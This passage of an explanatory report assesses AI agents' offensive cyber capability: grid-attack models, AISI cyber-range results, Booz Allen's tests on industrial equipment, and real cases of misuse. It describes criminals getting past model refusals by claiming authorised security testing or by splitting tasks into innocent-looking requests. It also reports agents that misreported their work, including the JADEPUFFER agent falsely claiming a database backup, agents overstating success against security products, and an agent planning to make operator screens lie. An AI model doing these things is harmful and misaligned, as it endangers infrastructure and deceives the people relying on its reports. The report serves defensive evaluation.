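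Fear could plausibly keep the damaged plants and others of the same design offline for days, or even weeks. It seems less likely to keep half of a 15-state region dark. Hundreds of companies would have to resist pressure from their customers and the government to restart their plants. Some of those companies own wind farms and hydroelectric plants, which have little in common with the machines that burned. Lloyd's itself points out that American plants use many combinations of equipment and software, which limits how far one attack can spread. That variety should also make it easier to decide which plants are safe to restart.

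### Hijacked batteries

Newer models cover attacks on other equipment that computers can switch on and off in bulk, rather than attacks on generators. Large batteries are an obvious candidate. They earn money by steadying the grid's frequency, supplying power within moments when it falls and absorbing power when it rises. If a hacker made many of them do the opposite, they would unbalance the grid.

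In August 2026 the London security company Centrii published *Gridlock*, a report on what such an attack could do. According to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as 'billion-dollar-blackouts' loom* (2026), hackers who controlled about 1,500 battery units in Texas, 5.4 percent of the state's total, might be able to destabilize the grid. Centrii estimates that this could affect 30 million people and cost $12 billion to $65 billion. For Great Britain, it estimates that control of about 400 units, 29 percent of the total, might be enough, and predicts a national blackout affecting 67 million people and costing £2 billion to £10 billion.

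Centrii estimated a 92 percent chance of at least one major battery attack by 2031, meaning one that affects a million people or more. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer ran Centrii's model 10,000 times with different random values and counted how many runs included such an attack. The result depends on the model's assumptions. *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* (Zorz, 2026) notes that these include the rate at which hackers succeed in breaking in, a 15 percent yearly gain in their abilities and rapid growth in the number of batteries. No attack of this kind has happened, so there is no record to check the assumptions against.

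Zorz also found that the report's estimate of 1,500 units for Texas is inconsistent with another of its estimates, that as few as 11 to 21 somewhat larger units could destabilize a regional grid. Centrii extrapolated the second figure from other researchers' work on a small test network. If it were close to right for a real grid, the attack would be far easier than the main estimate implies. But the number of units may be a poor guide to the difficulty either way, because many owners hand control of their batteries to a few shared online platforms.

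A 2019 power cut in Britain gives a rough check on the claim of a national blackout. Centrii's figures imply that 400 average British units could deliver about 1,900 megawatts. Britain lost about that much generation within a few minutes on 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike. The frequency fell far enough to trigger automatic load shedding, which cut off roughly a million customers. The rest of the country kept its power, and the network companies reconnected all the customers within an hour, though many trains were stuck for longer. Hijacked batteries could disrupt the grid more than failed generators, since they can draw power from it as well as stop supplying it, and the British grid has changed since 2019. Even so, Centrii would need to explain why a disturbance of similar size should now black out everyone.

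Centrii advises energy companies on cyber risk, and its chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, calls protecting batteries "one of the highest-return decisions available anywhere in the business". The danger may be real, but the 92 percent figure deserves little weight.

### Data centres as a disturbance

Data centres that train AI models can change their power use very quickly, because thousands of chips may start and stop calculating together. Anyone who rents those chips partly controls how much electricity they draw. In 2026, two groups of researchers asked whether a malicious customer could use that control to disturb the grid without hacking any grid equipment.

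*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) studied extremely rapid changes in power use. The researchers built a miniature grid at Zhejiang University in China with a simulated solar supply, household appliances and six graphics chips, the type of processor used for AI. The setup drew about 8 kilowatts, as much as three or four electric kettles. The researchers found they could distort the current flowing into the backup power unit that connected the computers to the grid.

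The larger tests were all computer simulations. In a simulated local network that got 90 percent of its power from sources such as solar panels, the disturbance made the system unstable. The team then assumed a local disturbance equal to 2 percent of total demand in a model of the European transmission grid. In that model, 1,238 lines disconnected over 13 stages, leaving 81 percent of demand unmet.

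Causing a continental blackout would be far harder than producing the effect in the laboratory. On a grid the size of Europe's, 2 percent of demand is several thousand megawatts, hundreds of thousands of times the power of the miniature grid. The model of the local network treated all the chips as perfectly synchronized, which the researchers acknowledge is a worst case. In their measurements, the researchers also found that the computers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation, although some of it reappeared further along in a slower form.

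Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Rented Oscillations*. They argue that a data centre's power equipment largely absorbs changes as fast as those in the Zhejiang experiments, so the effect would not reach far beyond the site. They studied slower swings instead. With permission, they made part of one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers raise and lower its power use in a regular pattern. The voltage at their laboratory, about a kilometre away on the same substation, rose and fell by 0.2 volts in the same pattern.

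That is a small fraction of one percent of normal supply voltage, and no customer would notice it. The researchers used only a modest share of the computer, and its batteries and flywheels may have smoothed out some of the effect. Still, the experiment shows that computing work can measurably affect the grid outside the building. Alexakis and colleagues relied on simulations for the more serious effects, using a stand-in for Saudi Arabia's transmission network. In the simulations, swings of several megawatts or more could push generators' control systems to their limits, which made the swings worse.

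The same problem can arise without an attacker. In their model of a data centre shared by many customers, total power use stayed fairly steady when the training jobs all ran at different rhythms. When three large jobs with similar rhythms made up 40 percent of demand, the total swung by 29 percent of its average, although nobody had coordinated them. Real data centres have already caused this kind of trouble, including sustained oscillations on the network of Dominion Energy, an American utility. The researchers propose adjusting the timing of the jobs so that their swings cancel out. This would slow the computing somewhat, but it would work against both attacks and coincidences.

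## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks and industrial equipment

In 2017 Robert Knake thought a serious attack on the US grid would require a team with rare and varied skills. Researchers can now measure how many of those skills an AI agent has by giving it a goal inside a simulated network and recording how far it gets. At the start of 2026 no publicly released model had finished a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two models had broken into a much better protected one in every completed run. Tests on industrial equipment are fewer and harder to compare, and the company that ran the most ambitious one sells protection against such attacks.

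### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The longest series of measurements comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before and after release. It first used puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which players look for a flaw in a prepared system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and left out most of the monitoring that a real intruder would face. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out many steps in sequence and recover when one fails.

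One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company's office network, where the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the institute's data, describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones and spread over several machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 14 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both ranges, the agent starts with a foothold in the network, and nobody is defending the network.

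The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8 with the same computing budget. The best single run reached step 22.

That run was further from the end than the number of completed steps suggests. AISI estimates that the 22 steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours, an average of 16 minutes each. The 10 remaining steps, where the agents were stopping, are slower and more difficult for people too, averaging 48 minutes each.

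Agents also completed more steps when AISI gave them a larger budget of tokens, the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, which would take an agent that averaged 9.8 steps to between 15 and 16. The user needs no extra skill to get this improvement, only more money, although the next gain of the same size costs ten times as much. AISI found no budget at which the improvement stopped.

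The agents did much worse on Cooling Tower. The most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and none got past the third, but they were the first to complete any of the steps reliably.

Within months, AI models had completed both ranges. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The model improved without a new product release, so a model's name alone may not be enough to tell what it can do.

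OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in the institute's first report on it and 3 of 10 in a later one. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 10 percent would still have about a 7 percent chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and one with a true rate of 60 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding three or fewer times. Mythos Preview's true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 60 percent. It is more certain that an agent can finish the range at all.

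The ranges also had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An agent could therefore keep trying attacks, however easy to detect, until one worked. A person attacking a real utility that way would risk losing access at the first mistake.

### How quickly agents have improved

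AISI also has a set of shorter tasks, each testing a narrow skill such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one system. It uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had time horizons well above even the faster trend, and the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a still faster trend.

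These estimates are imprecise. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The institute timed people on just over a third of the whole collection and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what it allowed on the ranges, which makes the models look weaker than they are. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt.

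The general direction is better established. METR, a research non-profit, has found that time horizons for ordinary software work have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

The longest task in the collection would take an expert 12 hours. The people who attacked Ukraine's distribution companies in 2015 may have spent six months or more in the networks first. They probably spent some of that time waiting and reading manuals, and an agent reads faster, but tests this short give little idea of how an agent would manage a campaign lasting months.

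### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and contains no industrial equipment despite its name. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

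The institute had planted a weak route for the agent to find in its earlier ranges. It planted none in Zero Energy, and it followed many of the defensive practices that security specialists recommend to companies. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems. Agents began without a login and had to gain administrator control of the Windows computers in the research part. They received no guidance beyond that objective.

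The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for three OpenAI models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds the times and costs from the technical report:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solution | No solution |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
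| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated equipment fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The median of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs is a better guide to what a user could expect than its fastest run, which headlines focused on. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

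The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100 percent. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of twelve straight successes (0.78^12 is about 0.05). Even 78 percent would be a large advance on Mythos Preview's 6 in 10 on a much easier network.

AISI was struck by how the two Astra models succeeded. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different machines. When they lacked a tool they needed, they built one. AISI had not seen an agent do this in its earlier ranges. Industroyer could not have done it because it followed fixed instructions.

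The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. The most important came from a mistake in the network's setup, which let them reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines that faced the outside. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI considers the models to have effectively started with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately. Until it does, Zero Energy is better evidence about moving through a protected network than about getting into one.

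AISI also ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI uses to refuse or limit help with hacking. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra it tested between 10 and 13 November had not yet gone on sale. AISI warned that the results do not reflect public use (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). An ordinary customer who asked for the same attack should get a refusal. The results are still relevant to anyone who gets around the safeguards or steals the model, and may later be relevant to users of open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones.

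The defences were incomplete too. Software on the machines could block some harmful activity automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. AISI switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work properly in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onward, a weakness that is common in real companies.

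Other features of the range may have made it harder to attack than a real office. It was small, with no cloud services, no staff who might open a malicious attachment and none of the forgotten old machines found in most companies. A bigger network has more to search but also more weak points. The models also had no internet access during the test. That restriction matters because a model in an earlier test had used its permitted internet access to reach the developer platform GitHub, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026. An attacker's agent could look things up online, and a person could correct it when it went wrong. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human, so Zero Energy shows only what they can do alone.

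Together, these conditions make it impossible to know how often the models would break into a real company. The test does show that they can carry an attack through many unfamiliar steps without help, even when nobody has prepared a route. This is only the first part of a grid attack, because an agent would still have to cross from the office network into the control network.

### Which targets count as hardened

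OpenAI has a safety threshold called "Critical" for models with extreme hacking abilities. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers Zero Energy evidence that both Astra models fit the second description.

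*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that tests the security risks of AI models, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws. However, the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's findings, because Zero Energy was a simulation with one protection switched off and an unintended head start, and "hardened" has no agreed measure. A company may be hardened by most companies' standards and still have gaps that a better defended one has closed.

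Irregular also ran separate tests of individual skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent. Its score for evasion, the ability to act without setting off defences, was almost the same as the older model's, at 52 percent compared with 51 percent.

That matters for a grid attack because intruders have often needed to stay hidden while they learned how a particular company worked. An agent may learn faster, which would give defenders less time to notice it. Whether speed can make up for poor concealment depends on how quickly defenders respond, which tests on an undefended network can't measure.

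### Planning an attack on industrial equipment

Someone attacking a power plant has to plan the attack, reach the control network and make the equipment do something harmful. Published tests often cover only one of these steps. An agent's success at planning is little evidence that it can cause harm with the equipment, because a plan that looks sound can fail when a controller ignores a command or a machine is wired differently from the diagram.

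In *GridStratLLM*, Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) studied plans for attacks on electricity networks. They built an agent that plans how to combine several actions in an attack on an industrial network, and tried it with four leading models. They then examined the plans using two programs that monitor network traffic for signs of trouble, one free and one commercial. This is a more realistic test than judging a plan by reading it, because an attack that would work on unguarded equipment may be easy to spot.

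The two researchers also recorded 436 attacks, 212 of them coordinated, in a laboratory that connects real control devices to simulated equipment. The recording lasts 24 hours and 11 minutes, with an attack about every three minutes. They made it to train detection software, and it does not show that a model broke into a grid 436 times. A real substation may go years without an attack, so most alarms there from a detector trained on this recording would be false.

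### Reaching a control network

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. The laboratory runs the simulation for CISA, and it models in detail both the plant's computers and the physical process they control. The work was meant to help utilities defend themselves. A utility that can quickly repeat a known attack can change its defences and then check whether the change worked.

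Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had already built software that turned plain-English requests into complex series of actions, and had written some of the tools for those actions. Nobody timed a human team doing the same job. The comparison therefore measures how much an agent can speed up specialists who already know what they want to do, not whether an amateur could attack a plant alone.

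Claude did show some independence. One of the prepared tools sometimes failed, and in one run Claude recognised the failure and used a different known method to get the same result. Sonnet 4 was already out of date when Anthropic published the experiment. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has an interest in showing that Claude is useful for defence, but it also warns in the same account that better models could help attackers.

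A later study, from September 2026, used Claude to work on industrial controllers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, called the news very bad for critical infrastructure but not yet disastrous. This suggests that AI can't yet attack such equipment reliably, which fits the results on Cooling Tower, where the best model failed in most of its attempts.

Cooling Tower remains the clearest measurement of an agent working through an industrial attack by itself, because AISI fixed the number of steps and published how often the model reached the end. The test is limited because the range is small and undefended and the equipment is simulated.

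### Moving equipment

Six weeks after Fadilpašić's article, the American consulting and defence company Booz Allen Hamilton published results of tests on real equipment. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, contains a mock manufacturing plant with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including working controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The network is divided into protected layers, as in a real factory. The AI models met all eight objectives the company set. In the last one, an agent found the robotic arm, gained administrator control of it and moved it.

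Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the agents started with only the plant's network address ranges. They had no engineering drawings, program code or advice about industrial equipment. They still worked out much of the plant's control system on their own, a job that Knake had expected to need human experts.

The agents were also fast. In one run, an agent went from breaching the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the same time. Staff might not be able to notice an alarm, work out what it meant and call somebody with the authority to shut off a connection in that time.

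In the result most directly relevant to power grids, an agent identified a protective relay as important for safety and worked out a way to monitor it and, under the right conditions, perhaps take control of it. The agent did not actually take control of the relay. The plan still matters because disabling relays was the step at which Industroyer failed in 2016.

The agents could also notice and correct their own mistakes. In one scenario, an agent tried to alter the screens operators use to run the plant, but changed the wrong copy. When nothing happened, it looked for the cause, found the right copy and took over the display. It also found a gateway with live connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified, and concluded that it could send them commands while making "the operator screens lie." In a real plant, false readings could keep staff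 from acting in time. Operators who distrust their screens can check the equipment itself, but that takes time at a large site.

The laboratory's firewalls and other security tools slowed the agents or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a setting on the equipment prevented an agent from starting a motor remotely. The agents often found another method. The motor setting suggests a protection that may matter a good deal on a grid, since even a capable agent cannot remotely operate a switch that someone has to move by hand.

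The agents mostly used the devices' ordinary commands and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. The test is therefore better evidence that agents reduce the time and expertise needed for an attack than that they enable a new kind of attack. It also doesn't show how the agents would perform in a plant that had changed its passwords and restricted those commands.

The test's rules required the agents to pause for a person's approval before any physical action, so the movement of the arm was not quite an autonomous attack. But the pause was a safety precaution, and there is no sign that the agents needed help at that point. It seems reasonable to conclude that an AI agent can move equipment in an unfamiliar, poorly protected plant.

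How often it can do so is less certain. "Eight of eight" counts objectives, not attempts, so it cannot be compared with 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower. A company that chooses both the plant and the objectives can also unintentionally make a test easier or harder. A factory is only a partial stand-in for a grid. Both use controllers and operator screens, but an attacker could move an arm in a factory without knowing which breakers to open on a grid, or whether the rest of the network would absorb the loss.

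### What the testers sell

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in its results, because it sells AI security products and benefits if customers believe both that the danger is serious and that it can be stopped. Its earlier report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), tested 18 American and Chinese models on company networks and concluded that the best could carry out an intrusion, from first access to full control of the network, without human direction. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that the company also found a set of defensive measures that cut the agents' success by more than 95 percent. The same article describes an addition to Booz Allen's line of AI security products.

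The results may still be right despite that commercial interest. Few others besides companies that sell industrial security have both the equipment and the experts for such tests, and Booz Allen reported failures that an advertisement could have left out. But a buyer of security services would want someone else to repeat the experiments before relying on the numbers.

AISI does not sell security products, which is one reason to give its results more weight. A government institute can still have reasons to emphasise a danger it exists to study. The long list of limitations it published with Zero Energy makes exaggeration less of a worry, because readers can judge how far the range differs from their own networks.

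### What nobody has measured

None of AISI's published results on these ranges involves a team of people trying to stop the agent. Some researchers have begun to add defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments that set an attacking AI agent against a defending one. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested whether agents could get past protective software on the machines they attacked. Agents sometimes did, but they left warning signals under pressure from defences. They also struggled with the long series of steps after a break-in, and their results varied a lot between runs.

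That study came out in June 2026, and the two Astra models have since done much better on a long attack. The warning signals may be a more lasting problem for the agents, because GPT-6 Astra scored no better than its predecessor in evasion. A human team can respond to a signal in ways that automatic software does not, such as disconnecting the control network and running the equipment by hand, or watching the intruder to learn its goal. A useful test would put experienced utility staff in a realistic control room, without telling them when the attack would begin, and compare an agent's results with those of human attackers. It would also have to include ordinary faults and false alarms, which compete for the staff's attention.

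Existing tests have also involved one network or plant at a time. In the Lloyd's scenario, the attackers wreck 50 generators within a short time. If an agent had the same 3 in 10 chance of success at each plant that Mythos Preview had on Cooling Tower, it would have to attack about 167 plants to expect 50 successes. The computing would cost only about $28,000 at Zero Energy's median of $168 a run. But the agent would fail at about 117 plants, and any of those failures could alert operators at the others.

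In practice the chances would not be independent, because an attack that works on one plant might work on every plant with the same equipment and fail on every plant with different equipment. The agents would also have to keep their access while waiting for one another, then act together. Success on one range, even in every run, does not measure this skill, which is different from finishing a single attack as quickly as possible.

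The tests also have not shown that an AI agent can cause lasting physical damage. Cooling Tower and the Pacific Northwest water plant were simulations, and Booz Allen's agent moved a robotic arm without breaking anything. Keeping a region without power for weeks would take far more than operating a machine. The 2007 Aurora test wrecked a real generator, but its protection had been switched off. Nobody has published a comparable test in which an AI agent had to defeat the protection first.

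## Data theft and ransomware run by AI, in the laboratory and in real attacks

An AI agent can steal or encrypt data without breaking any machinery, so researchers can test much of the crime on ordinary computers. A university team did so in the summer of 2025. That same summer, a criminal used an agent to extort real organisations. In July 2026, investigators described a ransomware attack in which an agent did nearly everything after a person had set it up. None of the investigators reported that a victim paid. So far, AI seems to have helped criminals more with breaking into networks than with making money from the break-ins.

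### A prototype that writes its own code

Ordinary ransomware is a finished program, and security software can often recognise its code. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built by researchers at New York University, that carries instructions in plain English instead. Once it is running on a machine, the prototype sends the instructions to a language model, which writes the malicious code. If the code fails, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again. The researchers never saw the model produce the same code twice.

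The attack has four phases. During reconnaissance, the model surveys the machine and lists its files. In the leverage phase, it picks out the files the owner would most want to protect. It then launches the attack, choosing whether to copy, encrypt or destroy those files. Finally, it notifies the victim with a ransom note.

The team tried the prototype on a simulated personal computer, a simulated company server and a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files for each machine and hid ten sensitive files, such as tax returns or passwords, in each set. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI, one about six times the size of the other. Both models nearly always chose theft for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller.

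| | Personal computer (theft) | Company server (encryption) | Controller (destruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files found, larger model | 83% | 78% | 48% |
| Sensitive files found, smaller model | 78% | 72% | 38% |
| Runs in which the action worked, larger model | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Runs in which the action worked, smaller model | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The models were worst at recognising important files on the controller, where many of these files held settings rather than private data. This is somewhat reassuring for owners of industrial equipment, but losing four or five of ten critical files could still stop a machine.

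A criminal can only sell a victim's files back if the encryption can be reversed. The larger model always wrote the encryption correctly, but the smaller one did so in only one of its eight successful runs. A criminal could have adjusted the decryption tool to cope with most of the errors, but in rare cases the errors would have made the files unrecoverable.

The larger model often refused to read out the contents of private files. It read them out in only 10 to 40 percent of runs, compared with 90 to 100 percent for the smaller model. These refusals did not stop the attack, because the prototype could encrypt files the model had not read. Each request reached the model separately, so it never received the whole plan, and most requests looked fairly innocent on their own.

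A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which Raz and colleagues estimated would cost about $0.70 with GPT-5, a commercial model. They did not test GPT-5, because commercial providers block such requests and may close the customer's account. Criminals who ran an open-weight model themselves would avoid both the fee and the provider's restrictions, but they would need a powerful enough computer.

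The experiment covers only the end of a ransomware attack. The researchers assumed that the prototype was already running on the victim's machine, and it did not try to spread, hide from security software or negotiate. In one run that they monitored closely, it caused little of the heavy disk activity that usually reveals ransomware. But it encrypted only nine files in that run, far fewer than a gang would have to encrypt to halt a company.

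The prototype also caused a false alarm. During testing, the team uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware*. The security company ESET found it there without knowing where it came from. Some people took it for real criminal malware, although ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) noted that nobody had seen it in an actual attack and that it might be a proof of concept. The researchers then contacted ESET, which published an update on 3 September, and NYU Tandon gave its own account in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

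### Extortion with a programming agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes real attacks in which a criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data and demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000 in Bitcoin, but did not encrypt anything.

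Claude worked on nearly every part of the crime. It looked for ways into networks, collected passwords and sorted the stolen records. It used the victims' financial data to judge how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned their budgets and the regulators that could penalise them. It also drew up fallback plans, such as selling the data or extorting individual donors. The DragonForce group charges its affiliates for similar analysis. The criminal had given Claude, a commercial product, standing instructions that described the work as authorised security testing.

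Anthropic's accounts of how much the person did seem to conflict. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Less than three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had still been closely involved in directing the work in this case. Both statements could be true if Claude carried out the technical steps while the criminal kept telling it what to do next, which would make the campaign AI-orchestrated at most. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not report whether anyone had paid.

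Infosecurity Magazine mentions another case from the same report, in which a criminal used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware. The extortion campaign is more worrying because Claude did the affiliates' work as well as the developer's.

### Spying on about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger and better organised operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into only a handful. Their aim was espionage, but stealing data for ransom takes much the same work.

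The group built a system that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. Its members told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at several operations a second during the busiest periods. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours while its operator worked for two to ten minutes.

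The operators needed only a few minutes for those decisions, but the attack would have stopped if they had not made them. It was therefore orchestrated rather than autonomous. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

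Sceptics objected to how little evidence Anthropic published. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Attack Story* points out that the report contains no network addresses, file fingerprints or other technical traces, which security companies usually share so that defenders can look for the same attackers. Without such traces, outsiders cannot confirm who ran the campaign or how much of it Claude did. Anthropic estimates 80 to 90 percent, but explains this figure only in general terms, by the speed and pattern of the requests. Network addresses would have been more useful than file fingerprints, which might not have helped much because the attackers mostly used freely available security tools.

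Anthropic has reasons to make Claude look capable, and it used the report to recommend AI for defence. But companies don't like to announce that spies used their products, and Anthropic's admissions that Claude made things up and that few break-ins succeeded make its account more believable. The disputed percentage may not matter much, because it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how hard that work was.

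### Testing ways to avoid detection

In June 2026 the security company Sophos published *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, which describes AI agents building a toolkit for criminals. The toolkit is meant to hide an intruder's activity inside a network, which a ransomware gang needs to do before it can steal or encrypt very much. Sophos linked the work to known ransomware and data-theft operations.

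The attacker had set up test machines with three widely used security products, including Sophos's own. AI agents, at least one of them running Claude Opus 4.5, read published security research, picked out techniques and helped test them. The result was nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques. Sophos discovered this because one of the machines set off its alerts.

People still ran the project, giving the agents their roles, reviewing the results and helping decide what to change. A part of the toolkit that explored victims' networks chose its actions from a fixed list, although it looked as if an AI was controlling it. The agents' reports are also doubtful. They recorded mostly failures at first and later almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos found that the test records do not necessarily support this. An attacker who believed the reports and used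 the tools might have been caught quickly.

Here, AI assisted with a long and tedious job. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that in cybercrime generally, AI is speeding up familiar attacks, with limited evidence of entirely new kinds. For *Fake AI, real malware*, Sophos reviewed 86 cases from the year to 29 June 2026 that its staff had tagged for AI involvement, and confirmed only 34. The article is largely about criminals who pass off malware as AI products, so the number of attacks that an agent ran may be much smaller.

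### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) uses its title as the name of the operator behind the attack, although many later accounts use it for the AI agent. The agent broke into a server through a flaw in its software for building AI applications. The software's makers had fixed the flaw in April 2025, but nobody had installed the update. The agent's target was a separate database server, whose owner Sysdig has not named.

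Sysdig reported that the agent searched the first server for passwords and other secrets. On the second, it took control of a service that held the settings for the victim's applications, encrypted 1,342 of those settings and deleted the originals. It left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. Sysdig counted more than 600 separate pieces of code. When one login failed, the agent worked out a likely cause and sent a correction 31 seconds later.

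The first server was probably a decoy. Clark mentions that the agent read and acted on text that somebody had planted there, and a decoy would explain how Sysdig recorded the attack in such detail.

The attack was badly botched as extortion. The agent created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so even a victim who paid could not have recovered the settings. The payment address in the ransom note is a well-known example from Bitcoin's technical documentation. It belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, so the operator may have chosen it deliberately. Or the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent wrote that it had backed up the databases before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had.

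ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, an assessment by another security company, calls the output of autonomous agents unreliable and likely to produce ransom demands that do not work. Its main examples are the lost key and the odd payment address. It also cites Sicarii, a 2026 ransomware program with an encryption error introduced by AI, which reportedly made recovery impossible even with a decryption tool. Two or three cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step and still leave the criminal with no working decryption to sell.

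### How much did the agent do alone?

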